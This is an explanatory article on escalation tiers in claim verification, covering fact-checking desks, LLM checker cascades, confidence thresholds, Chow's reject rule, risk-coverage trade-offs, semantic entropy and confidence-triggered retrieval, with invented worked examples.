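# When a claim needs a costlier check: escalation tiers in human and automated verification

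## How tiered checking works and what it trades off

Tiered checking uses a quick check for most claims and a slower, more thorough one for the rest. Fact-checking organisations, online platforms and many AI systems that test text for errors work this way because thorough checking takes too many resources to apply to every claim. Full Fact (2025), an independent British fact-checking organisation, reports that its team can go through only a tiny fraction of the interviews, parliamentary debates, articles and posts that might contain something worth correcting. The people who build and run tiered systems disagree about how to decide which claims get the thorough check.

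Here, a claim is a statement that someone can check and find true, false or unsettled, and the verdict is that finding. Working fact-checkers use a wider range of verdicts. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) lists partially true, misleading and impossible to judge alongside true and false. A tier is one level of checking, with its own cost and accuracy. Escalation means sending a claim to a costlier tier, and the escalation rate is the share of claims escalated.

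### A fact-checking desk

Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support*, interviewed eight people from Full Fact and a mainstream UK news organisation in late 2021. In both places, editors and fact-checkers began the day by choosing which claims to pursue, based on how far a claim had spread, who had made it and how much harm it could do. In the field, how much a claim deserves a fact-checker's time is called its checkworthiness. Fact-checkers may keep watching claims they don't pursue. The news organisation watched one about the drug ivermectin for months, until people began rushing out to buy the drug and the claim crossed what a fact-checker there called the harm threshold. In general, a threshold is the score at which a system escalates a claim, though at a fact-checking desk editors judge the score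 instead of computing it.

Some claims need little work. Full Fact has seen people confuse the number of patients on National Health Service waiting lists with the number of cases well over 50 times, and its researchers can usually answer a new instance from what they have already written. Full Fact's *How we fact check* describes a longer procedure for new claims: researchers work out what the speaker meant, ask the speaker for a source, gather evidence and write the article, and another researcher reviews it before publication. Two further steps are escalations in the strict sense, because they apply only to some claims. The team consults outside experts when it needs help finding or understanding the evidence, and the Director may also review an article on a politically sensitive topic. By contrast, the news organisation that Procter and colleagues studied consulted experts by default,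 to protect its reputation for impartiality.

Other claims never get a verdict, because nobody picks them up or because the evidence does not exist. Nakov and colleagues point out that governments in many countries choose not to publish the statistics a check would need. Declining to give a verdict is called abstention, whether or not another tier then takes the claim.

### An AI system that checks a sentence against a document

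Many AI products answer questions by retrieving documents for a language model to use as evidence. The model can still produce sentences that the documents do not support, so developers add a checker. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) studied a two-tier checker on 495 claims that human annotators had labelled. A claim that is true in the world but missing from the document counts as unsupported.

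Each claim goes first to jev-1.13.0, a commercial model that writes no text but returns a verdict of "supported" or "not supported", along with a probability. That probability determines its confidence, which is a checker's estimate of the probability that its own verdict is right. For example, if Jev gives "supported" a probability of 0.15, the verdict is "not supported" at 0.85 confidence. If the confidence clears the threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the claim goes to GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive language model from OpenAI, whose answer is final. A chain of automated checkers ordered from cheapest to most expensive, like this one, is called a cascade.

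Raising the threshold sends more claims to Astra, which costs more but lets fewer unsupported claims through. Jev alone costs about 5 cents per 1,000 claims and lets 23.2% of the unsupported ones through. At a threshold of 0.80, 17.2% of claims go to Astra, the cost rises to $1.62 and 20.2% of unsupported claims get through. At the highest threshold Do Rosario and Atef tried, 64.8% of claims go to Astra, the cost is $6.43 and 13.6% of unsupported claims get through. Astra alone lets about the same share through (14.1%) for $8.93. Do Rosario and Atef both work at CustomGPT.ai, whose product includes claim verification. They simulated the cascade from stored answers, so the prices leave out retries and the second network call.

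A confidence threshold can apply to only one kind of verdict. In the checker behind *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), the first tier is a model that judges whether one text follows from another. The checker accepts this model's "supported" verdict if the confidence is above 0.99, and sends ambiguous or low-confidence claims to a costlier language model. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, use a small language model, a large one and a human expert, with separate thresholds for escalating and abstaining. The system passes a question from the small model to the large one when confidence is low. If the confidence estimate is itself too uncertain, the system abstains and the expert takes the question.

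### What checking costs, and what skipping it costs

The most obvious drawback of a deep check is its expense. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), the cheapest models generate a misinformation article for about 0.1 US cents, but verifying it with a fact-checking agent, an AI system that searches the web and reasons over what it finds, costs more than 20 cents. Web searches make up roughly two-thirds of the checking cost on average. Human checks take staff time, which is limited. Of the 141 organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees and 38.3% had cut staff during the year.

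Delay is a separate drawback. Nakov and colleagues note that over half the spread of some viral claims happens within ten minutes of posting. A desk that contacts the claimant and waits for a second reviewer will rarely finish that quickly. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) put a dollar value on delay in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*. They suggest that a hospital using a language model for medical notes might value a mistake at over $100 and a minute's wait at perhaps $1. For a shop's search engine, a mistake might cost $1, while every extra tenth of a second drives customers away.

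A false pass, in which a tier accepts a false or unsupported claim as sound, is usually a worse error than rejecting a sound claim. In the document-checking case, rejecting a sound claim leads to a retry or a hedge in the answer, whereas a false pass approves something the model made up. An overall accuracy figure can hide which error a checker makes more often. Jev and Astra score 73.3 and 73.8 on the balanced accuracy measure that Do Rosario and Atef use, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims, but Jev passes far more of the unsupported ones.

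The last drawback is needless escalation, where the deeper check leaves the verdict no better. Jenq and Shen (2026), in *BudgetVerify*, sorted a language model's answers to questions about company financial reports into four groups: those already right, those that a light check fixes, those that only a heavier check fixes, and those that no available check fixes. Checking the first and last groups brings no improvement and can even do damage. In some of their tests, choosing a level of checking for each answer matched or beat applying the heaviest check to everything, and they suspect that the heavy check was revising correct answers.

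### A running example

Suppose 1,000 claims need checking. A cheap check costs 1 unit per claim and gets 100 of them wrong. A deep check costs 50 units per claim and is right 98% of the time, whichever claims it receives. These numbers are invented, and the 50-fold price gap is smaller than the 187-fold gap between Jev and Astra.

| Policy | Deep checks | Total cost (units) | Wrong verdicts left |
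|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check only | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Escalate 200 claims at random | 200 | 11,000 | 84 |
| Escalate 200 claims that include 60 of the mistakes | 200 | 11,000 | 44 |
| Deep check for every claim, no cheap check | 1,000 | 50,000 | 20 |

Suppose the 200 escalated claims include 60 of the 100 mistakes, leaving 40 among the 800 claims that were not escalated. The deep check gets 4 of its 200 claims wrong, bringing the total to 44 errors. If the 200 claims were chosen at random, they would contain only about 20 of the mistakes, and the total would be about 84 errors, assuming the deep check still got 4 wrong. Both policies run 200 deep checks, so the difference of about 40 errors is due entirely to the score used to pick the claims.

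A random-escalation control tests whether the method of choosing claims helps, by escalating the same number of claims at random. The control run by do Rosario and Atef escalated 30.9% of claims and gave a balanced accuracy of 73.4. Escalating the same share by lowest confidence gave 74.0, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 495 claims. In their data, most of the saving over using Astra for every claim came from escalating fewer claims, and little of it can be shown to come from choosing them well.

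Under the selective policy in the example, the first check decides 800 of the 1,000 claims, so its coverage is 80%. Its selective risk, the error rate among the claims it decides, is 40 in 800, or 5%. That is half the original 10%, but its blind-spot rate, the share of its mistakes that it accepts and never escalates, is 40 in 100, or 40%. Of the 200 escalations, 140 were unnecessary because the first check was already right. They take up 7,000 of the 10,000 units used for deep checks, and at 98% accuracy the deep check will turn about three of those right verdicts into wrong ones.

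### Calibration and discrimination

Picking out 60 of the 100 mistakes requires a score, usually the first-tier checker's confidence. Two different qualities make that confidence useful, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so verdicts that a well-calibrated checker gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right verdicts above wrong ones.

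If the first-tier checker reports 90% confidence on all 1,000 claims and is right on 900, it is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for choosing what to escalate because every claim ties. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses the same 90% case, and Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give a version at 60%. An operator who relied on such a score would in effect be choosing claims at random and would end up with the 84 errors.

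A checker might report 99% confidence on 800 claims and 97% on the other 200, but make 40 mistakes in the larger group and 60 in the smaller. It is poorly calibrated, since its true accuracies are 95% and 70%. But an operator who escalates the 200 lower-scored claims still sends 60 of the 100 mistakes to the deeper check and ends with 44 errors. When the number of deep checks is fixed, the scores only have to rank the claims correctly.

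The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) defines it for confidence as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the checker with two scores, a right verdict falls in the upper group 760 times in 900 and a wrong one in the lower group 60 times in 100. Multiplying these gives a 0.507 probability that the right verdict has the higher score. Half the probability of a tie adds 0.216, so the AUROC is 0.72. This is an ordinary figure, since Yona and colleagues, reviewing published results on factual questions, find that most values lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

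Jev's own figure is 0.722. Do Rosario and Atef also report 0.868 from the same probabilities, but that number measures how well the probabilities separate supported claims from unsupported ones. A checker can do that well and still give little warning of its own mistakes, and escalation depends on that warning.

### When a deeper check pays

Whether escalation is worth its price depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the cheap verdict is right, q the probability that the deep one would be, L the cost of a mistake and c the cost of the deep check. If the system accepts the cheap verdict, its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it escalates, it pays c and still faces an expected loss of (1 − q)L. Escalation is the better choice when

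c + (1 − q)L < (1 − p)L, which simplifies to (q − p)L > c.

The threshold leaves out the initial check because the system has already run it. For the average claim in the running example, p is 0.90, q is 0.98 and c is 50. If nothing else is known about the claim, escalating it makes sense only when the loss from a mistake, L, exceeds 50 / 0.08 = 625 units, the equivalent of 12.5 deep checks.

A score that discriminates changes this by splitting the claims into two groups with different break-even points. In the group of 200 with 60 mistakes, p is 0.70 and the break-even L falls to 50 / 0.28, or about 179. In the group of 800, p is 0.95 and the break-even L rises to 50 / 0.03, or about 1,667. If the loss from a mistake is less than 179 units, the system should accept every cheap verdict. If it is between 179 and 1,667, the system should escalate only the 200. Above that, it should give every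 claim a deep check.

Zellinger and Thomson found a similar pattern with language models on difficult mathematics questions. A single large model typically beat a cascade once a mistake cost as little as $0.10, but one cascade remained better at costs of up to $10,000 per mistake. Its first model, Llama 3.1 405B, did comparatively poorly on its own but worked better as a first tier. This fits their finding that a cascade's performance depends heavily on how well the first model's uncertainty indicates its errors.

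The same inequality can serve as a confidence threshold, with claims escalated when p < q − c/L. With L at 1,000, the threshold in the example is 0.93. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives this form for a language model that can hand over to a stronger one partway through an answer, and adds a term for the first model's remaining computation. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) uses a simpler version, p < 1 − c/L, which assumes that escalation has a fixed cost and always gives a right answer. That would raise the threshold to 0.95 and escalate some claims that are not worth escalating when the deep check is fallible. A threshold computed from costs also needs calibrated scores. The checker that reports 97% on claims it gets right 70% of the time would escalate none of them at 0.93, even though its ranking is sound.

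The idea is decades old. Fanconi and van der Schaar trace abstention to C. K. Chow's work on optical character recognition in 1957 and 1970. Shaikh traces the core of his problem to Abraham Wald's sequential test, which gathers evidence until the odds favor one answer strongly enough to stop. Paul Viola and Michael Jones built a well-known image-detection cascade in 2001. For a cascade of two classifiers, *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best policy passes a case on exactly when the second classifier's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of calling the second. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) derives the corresponding condition for language models, which is that at the best threshold, the expected gain from the more expensive model equals its weighted cost.

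It is hard to put numbers into the inequality because a desk's deep checks have no market price. But Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, any cap on escalations leads to the same choices as some value of c, so a desk can set a cap instead. If it has time for ten new claims today, an eleventh replaces the weakest of the ten only if checking it is expected to help more.

The cost of a mistake is even harder to estimate. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply a malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that a given error leads to a lawsuit. They calculate $333 per wrong diagnosis, though the same passage also puts the figure at about $1,000. Both figures cover only the cost to whoever pays the claim, not the harm to patients who never sue.

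The inequality is fairly uncontroversial, but people disagree about its terms because nobody observes p, q or L when a claim arrives. Many engineers rely on p, because the verdict often comes with a confidence score. Fact-checkers tend to focus on L and check the most harmful claims first. Others reply that a deep check is wasted unless it would improve the verdict, so they try to estimate q − p directly. People who distrust all these estimates prefer to deep-check every claim or a random share of them.

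## Escalating the claims the checker is unsure of

Many operators escalate the first checker's least confident verdicts. An automated checker can usually supply a confidence score for every claim, sometimes without extra computation, and nobody has to decide which claims matter most. If the scores are calibrated, every mistake does equal harm, and the deeper check is equally reliable on every claim, then escalating everything below a certain confidence gives the lowest expected loss of any rule that uses those scores.

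### Chow's rule

The argument goes back to C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters. The machine can either name a character or reject it, with a fixed penalty for each rejection. Chow's rule is to reject whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds that penalty. In the running example, this corresponds to a deep check that is never wrong. Setting q = 1 in (q − p)L > c gives the threshold p < 1 − c/L, which is 0.95 when the loss from a mistake is 1,000 units. Allowing for the deep check's errors lowers it to 0.93.

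Raising the escalation threshold from 0.93 to 0.95 can add more in checking costs than it saves in mistakes. Suppose the cheap checker's scores are calibrated and come in four levels: 96% on 400 claims, 94% on another 400, 80% on 100 and 60% on the last 100. It makes 16, 24, 20 and 40 mistakes at these levels, the usual total of 100. Both thresholds escalate the 200 least certain claims, which contain 60 of the mistakes, but 0.95 also escalates the 400 claims at 94%. Checking those 400 costs 20,000 units and cuts their mistakes from 24 to 8, which is worth only 16,000.

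Chow's second paper on the subject, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), adds that an operator can work out the error rate from the pattern of rejections. If the scores are calibrated, accepting the top two levels should leave 400 × 0.04 + 400 × 0.06 = 40 mistakes, which the operator can calculate without knowing the right verdict on any claim. If the checker is overconfident, the estimate will be too low.

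The rule treats p as known, but in practice engineers substitute the model's own probability. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) does this for a small language model paired with a larger one. The small model passes the next word to the larger one whenever the highest probability it assigns to any candidate word is below 1 − α, where α is the penalty for handing over.

The rule also treats q as constant. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that ranking cases by confidence gives the best possible order for escalation when the second tier has the same chance of error on every case. Ranking by confidence still works when q varies, if the least certain cases are also the ones where the second tier would help most. The running example meets this condition only because its deep check is right 98% of the time whichever claims it receives.

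### The risk–coverage curve

An operator who raises the threshold gets fewer mistakes among the accepted verdicts, but also fewer accepted verdicts. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call this the risk–coverage trade-off. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. The four confidence levels above give four points on it:

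| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Mistakes among accepted claims | Selective risk | Total loss (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 40% | 16 of 400 | 4.0% | 59,000 |
| 94% | 80% | 40 of 800 | 5.0% | 55,000 |
| 80% | 90% | 60 of 900 | 6.7% | 68,000 |
| 60% | 100% | 100 of 1,000 | 10.0% | 101,000 |

The last column adds 1,000 units for the cheap checks, 50 for each deep check and 1,000 for each mistake that either tier misses. This total is lowest at 80% coverage, the coverage at the 0.93 threshold. Selective risk is lowest at 40% coverage, but reaching that level takes 400 more deep checks, which add more units than they save by catching mistakes.

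If the scores did not separate correct claims from mistakes, the curve would be flat at 10%, since any share of the claims would contain the same proportion of mistakes. Perfect scores would rank all 100 mistakes below the 900 correct claims, so the operator could accept those 900 with no errors. Guaranteeing zero errors with a real checker is much harder. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that, on some kinds of data, even a simple linear classifier can guarantee zero errors only by abstaining on everything.

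Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured the trade-off between error rate and coverage on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. Their network classified 93.5% of the images correctly when it had to classify them all. When they asked for an error rate of at most 5%, it classified 96.0% of the test images. At 2% it classified 84.7%, and at 1% it classified 78.6%. The network is long out of date, but it shows a useful pattern, in which the first reductions in error left few images unclassified and later ones left many more. They used the network's highest output as the confidence score. Some researchers object to reading that output as a probability, but here it only had to rank the images.

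The curve also lets an operator set a threshold without knowing L. The operator can cap the number of escalations, which fixes the coverage, or set the highest acceptable selective risk and accept as many claims as possible within it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's cost-based rule, which ranks cases by expected loss and rejects those above a cutoff. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow's 1957 paper had already solved the version with a limit on rejections.

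Sometimes the cutoff falls within a group of claims that have the same confidence, and the operator has to choose at random which of them to accept. If the limit on selective risk in the example is 6%, the operator can accept the top 800 claims and 57 of the 100 at 80% confidence. Those 57 would add about 11 mistakes to the 40 in the top 800, making about 51 in 857.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

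All of this assumes that the operator knows how often the checker is wrong at each level of confidence. If the scores are not calibrated, the operator can estimate this from a sample of claims whose right verdicts are already known. But the lowest threshold at which the sample's error rate meets the target may still miss the target on other claims, because a sample's error rate can be below the true rate by chance, and searching for the lowest threshold tends to select thresholds where this has happened.

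Geifman and El-Yaniv account for the possibility that a threshold has a low error rate in the sample by luck. For each threshold they try, they count the mistakes among the accepted cases and calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. They use the threshold only if that upper bound is below the target.

The calculation uses the binomial distribution. If a checker's true error rate were 5%, it would accept 45 claims without a mistake slightly less than 10% of the time. So 45 accepted claims with no mistakes are just enough for an operator to conclude, at 90% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. If the sample contains one mistake, the operator needs 77 accepted claims.

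Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. To account for this, Geifman and El-Yaniv divide the permitted probability of failure among the steps of their search. A later method does not have to divide it, because it tests thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stops when the upper bound first exceeds the target.

The operator gets a guarantee with two probabilities, such as at least a 90% chance that the chosen threshold keeps the error rate among accepted claims at or below 5%. The 90% accounts for chance variation in the labelled sample. The 5% is an average over all accepted claims, so a checker could meet it while getting 2% of sports claims and 20% of vaccine claims wrong. The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, but few claims will then score above the threshold.

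The guarantee also assumes that new claims come from the same population as the labelled ones. This assumption is more plausible for a company checking the same kind of document every day than for a fact-checking desk at the start of an epidemic, when many claims are about something that did not exist when the desk labelled its sample.

### *Trust or Escalate*

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) combines guaranteed thresholds with a cascade of models. The models judge which of two texts is better, and a judgement counts as right if it matches the human preference, or the majority preference where there were several annotators. The standard is human opinion rather than fact, but the escalation works the same way as in fact-checking. The cheapest judge, Mistral-7B, goes first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if needed, to GPT-4-turbo.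 If GPT-4-turbo is not confident enough either, the system abstains.

Jung and colleagues found that the judges were overconfident, whether confidence was measured by the percentage a judge reported or by the probability of its answer. They therefore asked each judge the same question several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaged the probabilities. The average is low when these simulated annotators disagree. They then set the thresholds on 500 labelled cases, allowing a 10% chance of missing the target, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times with different random splits of the data.

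On a set of summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement with humans, they compared the cascade with simpler methods:

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, accepted at 0.90 confidence or more | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold that just meets the target on the sample | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with guaranteed thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

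The method in the third row shows the problem with lucky samples: it had almost the same coverage as the cascade but missed the target more than half the time. The cascade met the target in 90.8% of runs, as expected from the 10% allowance, and the two cheaper judges made 56.5% of its decisions. But it left 44.3% of the cases undecided, and these were probably the harder ones. When Jung and colleagues collected human judgements on a different dataset of chatbot conversations, people agreed with each other less often on the cases where the system abstained (81.5%) than on the ones it decided (90.2%).

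The savings depend on how many times the system queries each judge. On the chatbot conversations, with a target of 80%, a cascade that queried each judge once decided 77.6% of cases for 21.5% of the cost of using GPT-4-turbo for every case. With five simulated annotators and a target of 85%, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as querying GPT-4-turbo once per case, but 43% less than querying it five times per case. These figures include payments to OpenAI but not the cost of running Mistral-7B. The models and prices are out of date, but the method for setting thresholds does not depend on them.

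Jung and colleagues also tested the cascade on cases that differed from the labelled ones. They set the thresholds on answers written by one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. The result is encouraging, but the change was mild because both groups of answers came from the same collection of user conversations.

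### Getting a confidence score from a language model

An image classifier outputs a score for each category, but a language model outputs text, and there are several ways to turn that into a confidence score. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) separates the methods that need access to the model's internal numbers from those that need only its answers.

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the verdict is one word, that word's probability can serve as the confidence. For a longer answer, an operator can ask the model whether the answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" has 0.08, the confidence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 90%.

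Another option is to combine the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) describes adding up the logarithms of the probabilities or averaging them. The choice can reverse the ranking of two answers. An answer of ten tokens at 0.95 each has a total probability of 0.60, while an answer of two tokens at 0.80 each has 0.64, so the longer answer is less certain by the total but more certain by the average. Both methods can also hide one doubtful token, such as a date, among many safe ones. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which compares methods for models that handle both images and text, found that the uncertainty of the least certain token was a better guide than the average.

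The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This adds almost no computation and works with commercial models whose probabilities are not available. The operator can also look for phrases such as "probably" and convert them to numbers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such statements may reflect a communication style learned in training. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation*, 80.7% of the usable stated confidences were at the maximum value, whether the answer was right or wrong, so no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones within that group.

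**Agreement among repeated samples.** Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. If a checker gives the same verdict in nine runs out of ten, its confidence is 90%. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison in which agreement generally worked better than token probabilities, especially on ambiguous questions.

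The drawback is the cost of the extra runs. In the running example, ten runs of the cheap check on 1,000 claims cost 10,000 units, as much as the 200 deep checks and 9,000 more than a single run. Since a mistake costs 1,000 units, the extra runs are worthwhile only if the better score puts more than nine additional mistakes among the 200 escalated claims. Those claims would have to include at least 70 of the 100 mistakes, compared with 60 under the old score.

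**Semantic entropy.** Counting identical answers works for a verdict of "supported" or "not supported". It fails when the model answers in its own words, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. The method then measures how widely the answers spread across the clusters:

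SE = −Σ p(k) ln p(k),

where p(k) is the probability of cluster k and the sum runs over all clusters. In the simplest version, p(k) is the share of the sampled answers that fall in the cluster.

Suppose an operator asks a model ten times when a hospital opened. Seven answers mean 1932, two mean 1930 and one means 1923. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

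If all ten answers meant 1932, the entropy would be zero. If they split four, three and three, it would be 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three clusters. An ordinary entropy calculation on ten differently worded answers would give 2.30 in all three cases. High entropy means low confidence, so the operator escalates claims whose entropy is above a threshold instead of below one.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on models from 2023, using questions about general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, its AUROC for finding wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the clusters. The clustering can make a model appear uncertain when it is not, as when it separated answers that gave the year of a product launch from answers that gave the full date. A more serious limit is that the method misses a wrong answer the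 model gives every time, because the entropy is then zero.

Farquhar and colleagues first split longer texts into separate factual claims. For each claim, a model writes questions that the claim would answer. The original model answers each question three more times, and the method compares those answers with the claim. They tried this on 150 claims from short biographies written by GPT-4, and it detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

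These scores are not interchangeable. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared them in 16 combinations of task and prompt. Stated confidence rose with token probability in 15 of the 16, but its relationship with an entropy-based score was generally weaker and often the opposite of what was expected. An operator who changes the score therefore has to set a new threshold.

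When a checker works in several steps, its confidence in each step is not enough to decide whether to escalate. Suppose it searches for a document, finds the relevant passage and compares it with the claim, and each step is right 95% of the time. All three steps succeed 86% of the time if their errors are independent, and 95% of the time if the errors always occur together. The 0.93 threshold lies between these figures, so the decision depends on how the errors are related. Lin and colleagues point out that calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration for the whole task, and errors at different steps were related in their experiments.

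### A small model, a large model and a human expert

Fanconi and van der Schaar built a three-tier system in which a small model answers each question first. A model then estimates the probability that the answer is correct, and a statistical model fitted to 100 labelled examples adjusts that estimate. This produces a calibrated confidence and a standard deviation, which shows how uncertain the confidence is. The system passes the question to a large model if the confidence falls below a threshold, and to a human if the standard deviation exceeds another. They tested it mainly with the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama, on multiple-choice questions from school science tests and medical exams.

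Fanconi and van der Schaar measured how much accuracy each unit of extra spending gained, compared with moving from the small model to the large one. A score of zero is what an operator would get by sending questions to the large model at random. When the small model assessed its own answers, no method was clearly better than zero on any of the four question sets. The results improved when the large model assessed the small model's answer, which is cheaper than writing a new one. With the best method, each unit of spending gained 118% more accuracy than random escalation on the easier science questions and 38% more on the harder ones. On both sets of medical questions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

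They also ran the full system on 1,000 questions from each set, with the system adjusting its thresholds as it went. Its total loss, which combined mistakes, computing costs and requests for human help, was lower than that of either model alone on three of the four sets. On one of the medical sets the benefit was unclear, which they attributed to poor confidence estimates. No human took part in the test. The answer key supplied the response to every request for human help, so the top tier was never wrong, as Chow's rule assumes.

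The human tier departs from Chow's rule in another way. Fanconi and van der Schaar set the penalty for asking the human at a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, so under Chow's rule the system would ask whenever the estimated chance of a mistake was above 10%. Instead, it asks when the standard deviation of that estimated chance is high. If the large model has an estimated 60% chance of being right and the standard deviation is low, the system gives the answer, even though the expected penalty is four times the penalty for asking.

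## Looking up evidence only when a model is unsure

A language model can judge many claims using only what it learned in training. A system can also retrieve documents, add their text to the prompt and have the model judge the claim again. Retrieval is a middle tier because it costs more than relying on the model's memory but much less than a human check. It is also the clearest working example of escalation based on confidence. Developers have built many systems that search only when the model is unsure, and researchers have compared them with systems that always search or never do.

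With retrieval, unlike in a cascade of two models, the same model answers at both tiers, so the chance that the second verdict is right, q, depends heavily on what the search finds. Misleading documents can push q below p, the chance that the first verdict is right, and the search then does harm even if it is free.

### What triggers a search

Some early systems searched at fixed points. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one, IR-CoT, that searches after every step of the model's reasoning. This ties each step to outside evidence but wastes many searches. Later systems search only after a trigger, a signal that the model lacks the knowledge it needs.

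*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023) introduced FLARE, a system that uses token probabilities to decide when to search for evidence. The model drafts its next sentence, and FLARE checks the draft for low-probability tokens. If there are none, the model keeps the sentence. Otherwise, FLARE uses the draft as a search query, and the model rewrites the sentence with the retrieved documents in its prompt. For example, if the draft were "The hospital opened in 1932" and the model gave "1932" a probability of only 0.3, FLARE would search before including that date in the answer. FLARE checks a draft of the next sentence because the documents have to help with what the model is about to write.

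A low probability can also mean the model had several good wordings to choose from, such as "opened" and "was founded". *DRAGIN* (2024) combines two signals, which *IntrAgent* (2026) summarises as the model's uncertainty and the importance of each token. DRAGIN relies on attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. A doubtful date that later words depend on is therefore more likely to trigger a search than a doubtful verb. DRAGIN also uses attention to choose the words of the query, so it cannot run on some commercial models, which do not expose these weights.

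Other systems decide when to search in different ways. Self-RAG (2023) trains the model to write a special token when it needs a search. Adaptive-RAG (2024) uses a classifier that predicts how complex a question is, so the decision depends on the question rather than on a draft answer. SeaKR uses the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while producing each word. According to Shi and colleagues, the reasoning behind this approach is that internal states reflect a model's confidence more faithfully than the text it produces.

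By 2025 many developers had dropped the separate trigger and let the model request searches as it reasoned. Search-o1 does this through prompting, while Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to teach the model when to search and what to search for. Such systems have no explicit threshold for an operator to adjust.

### FIRE's loop

*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to fact-checking. At each step, a single prompt tells the model to rule on the claim if it is confident and otherwise to write a search query. The system adds the search results to the evidence and runs the prompt again.

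Suppose a model is checking the claim that 427 mammal species live in the Amazon. It starts with no evidence beyond its memory. It might put the number at roughly 400, be unsure of the exact figure, and write a query asking how many there are. If the results give "more than 430", the model might rule the claim false, ending the loop with a wrong verdict. If it is still unsure, it might instead search for a scientific count, find the figure of 427 and rule the claim true. The system stops searching when two consecutive queries or results are nearly identical, or when it reaches a set limit, at which point the model has to rule on the evidence it has.

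Xie and colleagues found an error like the one in this example, in which the evidence gave "more than 430" when the correct number was 427. FIRE also labels every claim true or false, with no option to abstain. An operator with human checkers could send them the claims that reach the search limit instead of forcing a verdict.

Xie and colleagues compared FIRE with three other fact-checking systems on 559 claims, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model of the time. FIRE's language model costs were 7.6 times lower than the average for the other systems, and its search costs were 16.5 times lower. The closest competitor was SAFE, which searches a fixed number of times for each claim. SAFE cost $3.36 in total and FIRE cost $0.34. Each search cost about a tenth of a cent, so SAFE ran about five searches per claim, while FIRE ran about one for every three claims.

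SAFE and FIRE had similar accuracy overall, but FIRE missed more false claims on one of the three datasets, FacTool-QA. SAFE caught 79% of that dataset's 56 false claims and FIRE caught 59%, a difference of about 11 claims. On the other two datasets, they caught nearly the same share. Xie and colleagues suggest that FacTool-QA depends more on rare knowledge. If so, FIRE did worst where the model's memory was weakest, which is where low confidence should have triggered more searches.

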